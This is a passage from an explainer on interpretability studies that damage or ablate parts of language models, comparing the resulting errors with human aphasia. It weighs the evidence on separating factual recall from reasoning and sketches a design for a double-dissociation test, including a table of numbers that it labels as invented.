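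Two related studies also compared errors of meaning with errors of sound. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) found that a damaged model could reproduce an individual patient's mix of errors, although it made too few sound-based ones. As Yang and colleagues note, a model can match that mix while failing on completely different pictures. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) used a damaged model's errors to predict where a patient with similar errors would have brain damage. The predictions beat chance in about two-thirds of the conditions tested.

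These studies compared broken grammar with loss of meaning, or errors of meaning with errors of sound, so none of them separated control from knowledge. When a damaged model calls a cat a dog, picture naming alone can't show whether its concept of a cat is blurred or whether the concept is intact and the model failed to select the right word.

Even the resemblance to aphasia is in doubt. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five models with about a billion parameters each and scored them on the same symptoms as patients. All the symptoms appeared, but in very different proportions and combinations than in people. They also warn that damage can put a model into a state that never arose in training. Its errors then show how it behaves under stress and may not reveal what the damaged part normally does.

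### Separating recall from reasoning

Other studies come closer because they test facts or reasoning directly. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for specialised neurons in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks covering language and formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task, they identified the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most, disrupted them, and measured how much accuracy fell on the other tasks.

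| Neurons disrupted | Drop on other tasks in the same domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | under 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The average drop within a domain was 25.9 points, but formal reasoning dominates that figure because it had 20 of the 46 tasks. The separation was still clear in every domain and held in all six models.

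The formal-reasoning tasks are arithmetic, logic and computer code, which mainly test execution. The formal-reasoning neurons should therefore not be mistaken for a control system, even though Han and colleagues match these tasks to a brain network that people also use for other demanding tasks. None of the domains was designed to test resistance to a habit or devoted to recalling facts. The task closest to semantic knowledge, which asks for the broader category a word belongs to, is one of the language tasks.

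Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tested factual recall in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They edited three layers of a 7-billion-parameter model to remove patterns in its parameters that matter little for most text but seem to help it recite memorised passages. The table shows how much of its original performance the model kept.

| Task | Performance kept |
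|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text provided | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The most useful result is that the edited model could still use facts in the prompt but had more trouble producing them from its parameters, so the edit hadn't simply made it worse at answering questions. The edit also reproduced the patients' rarity effect. Accuracy on the least common relationships, such as companies and their chief executives, fell by as much as 78%, while accuracy on the most common ones barely changed. The ordering by frequency is only approximate, but it suggests that when a model's storage really is damaged, rarity can be a sign of it.

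The edit reduced performance on mathematics even more than on factual recall. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Exact arithmetic may depend on memorised sums, or on parts of the network that are easy to disrupt. Logic survived the edit that impaired calculation, which is another reason not to treat "reasoning" as one ability.

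This is only half of a double dissociation, because it includes no damage that harms logic but spares factual recall. The recall questions might just be easier to disrupt, and tests differ greatly in this respect. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports that removing a major component reduced scores on a set of mathematical word problems to zero in nearly every case. On a test of telling true statements from common falsehoods, most drops were under 6%.

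In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) identified one set of components that was more active in factual recall and another that was more active in reasoning, then disabled each set in turn.

| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall components | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning components | −3% | −14% |
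| Random components | −2% | −2% |

This is the right kind of test, but the evidence is thin. The experiment used only 30 questions of each type, so a drop of 15 percentage points is four or five questions. The abstract mentions three families of models, but the experiment's description covers only one model, with 7 billion parameters. Some of the reasoning questions are also poor tests of reasoning. In one, the model is told that Paris is in France and France is in Europe, then asked which continent Paris is in, which it could answer from memory.

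Even if a larger study confirmed the result, it would only distinguish recall from multi-step reasoning. The questions weren't designed to make an instruction conflict with a habit, so the study can't show whether control and knowledge depend on different components.

### What would a convincing double dissociation look like?

A study could test control and knowledge in one model with four kinds of question. The facts would come either from the model's memory or from the prompt, and there would or wouldn't be a tempting wrong answer. With invented numbers, a clear result would look like this:

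| Accuracy (invented numbers) | From memory, no conflict | From memory, conflict | From the prompt, no conflict | From the prompt, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 90% | 80% | 98% | 90% |
| Knowledge damaged | 50% | 42% | 97% | 88% |
| Control damaged | 88% | 40% | 96% | 50% |

The second and fifth columns show the double dissociation. Damage to knowledge hurts recall even when nothing competes, but the model can still resist a habit when it is given the facts. Damage to control does the reverse. The fourth column shows that neither kind of damage stopped the model from reading the question and carrying out the steps. The third column is the least informative because both kinds of damage lower its scores by about the same amount.

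The researchers would have to choose the components using one set of questions and test the damage on other questions and other kinds of task. Otherwise they could repeat the result of the October study, in which the intended type of aphasia almost never appeared on new prompts. They would also need to damage equally large random sets of components for comparison, and to try more than one method of disabling components.

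The two kinds of damage should be about equally severe. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), which compares damage to comprehension with damage to production, measures severity by how much the damage changes the model's next-token predictions, a measure that favours neither ability. Such comparisons can easily go wrong. The study's researchers withdrew one statistic after finding that a term shared by both scores explained the apparent link between them.

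Undoing the damage should restore the right answers, not just change the wrong ones. In the October study, switching a single head back on often removed the aphasia-like speech, but the classifier labeled 80% of the resulting answers as scrambled text and only 13% as normal.

A result that passed all these checks would show that control and knowledge depend on partly different components, but it wouldn't prove that the model has a separate module for each. Roll and colleagues cite 1993 work by Plaut and Shallice, in which different kinds of damage to a small network without separate modules produced opposite patterns of failure.
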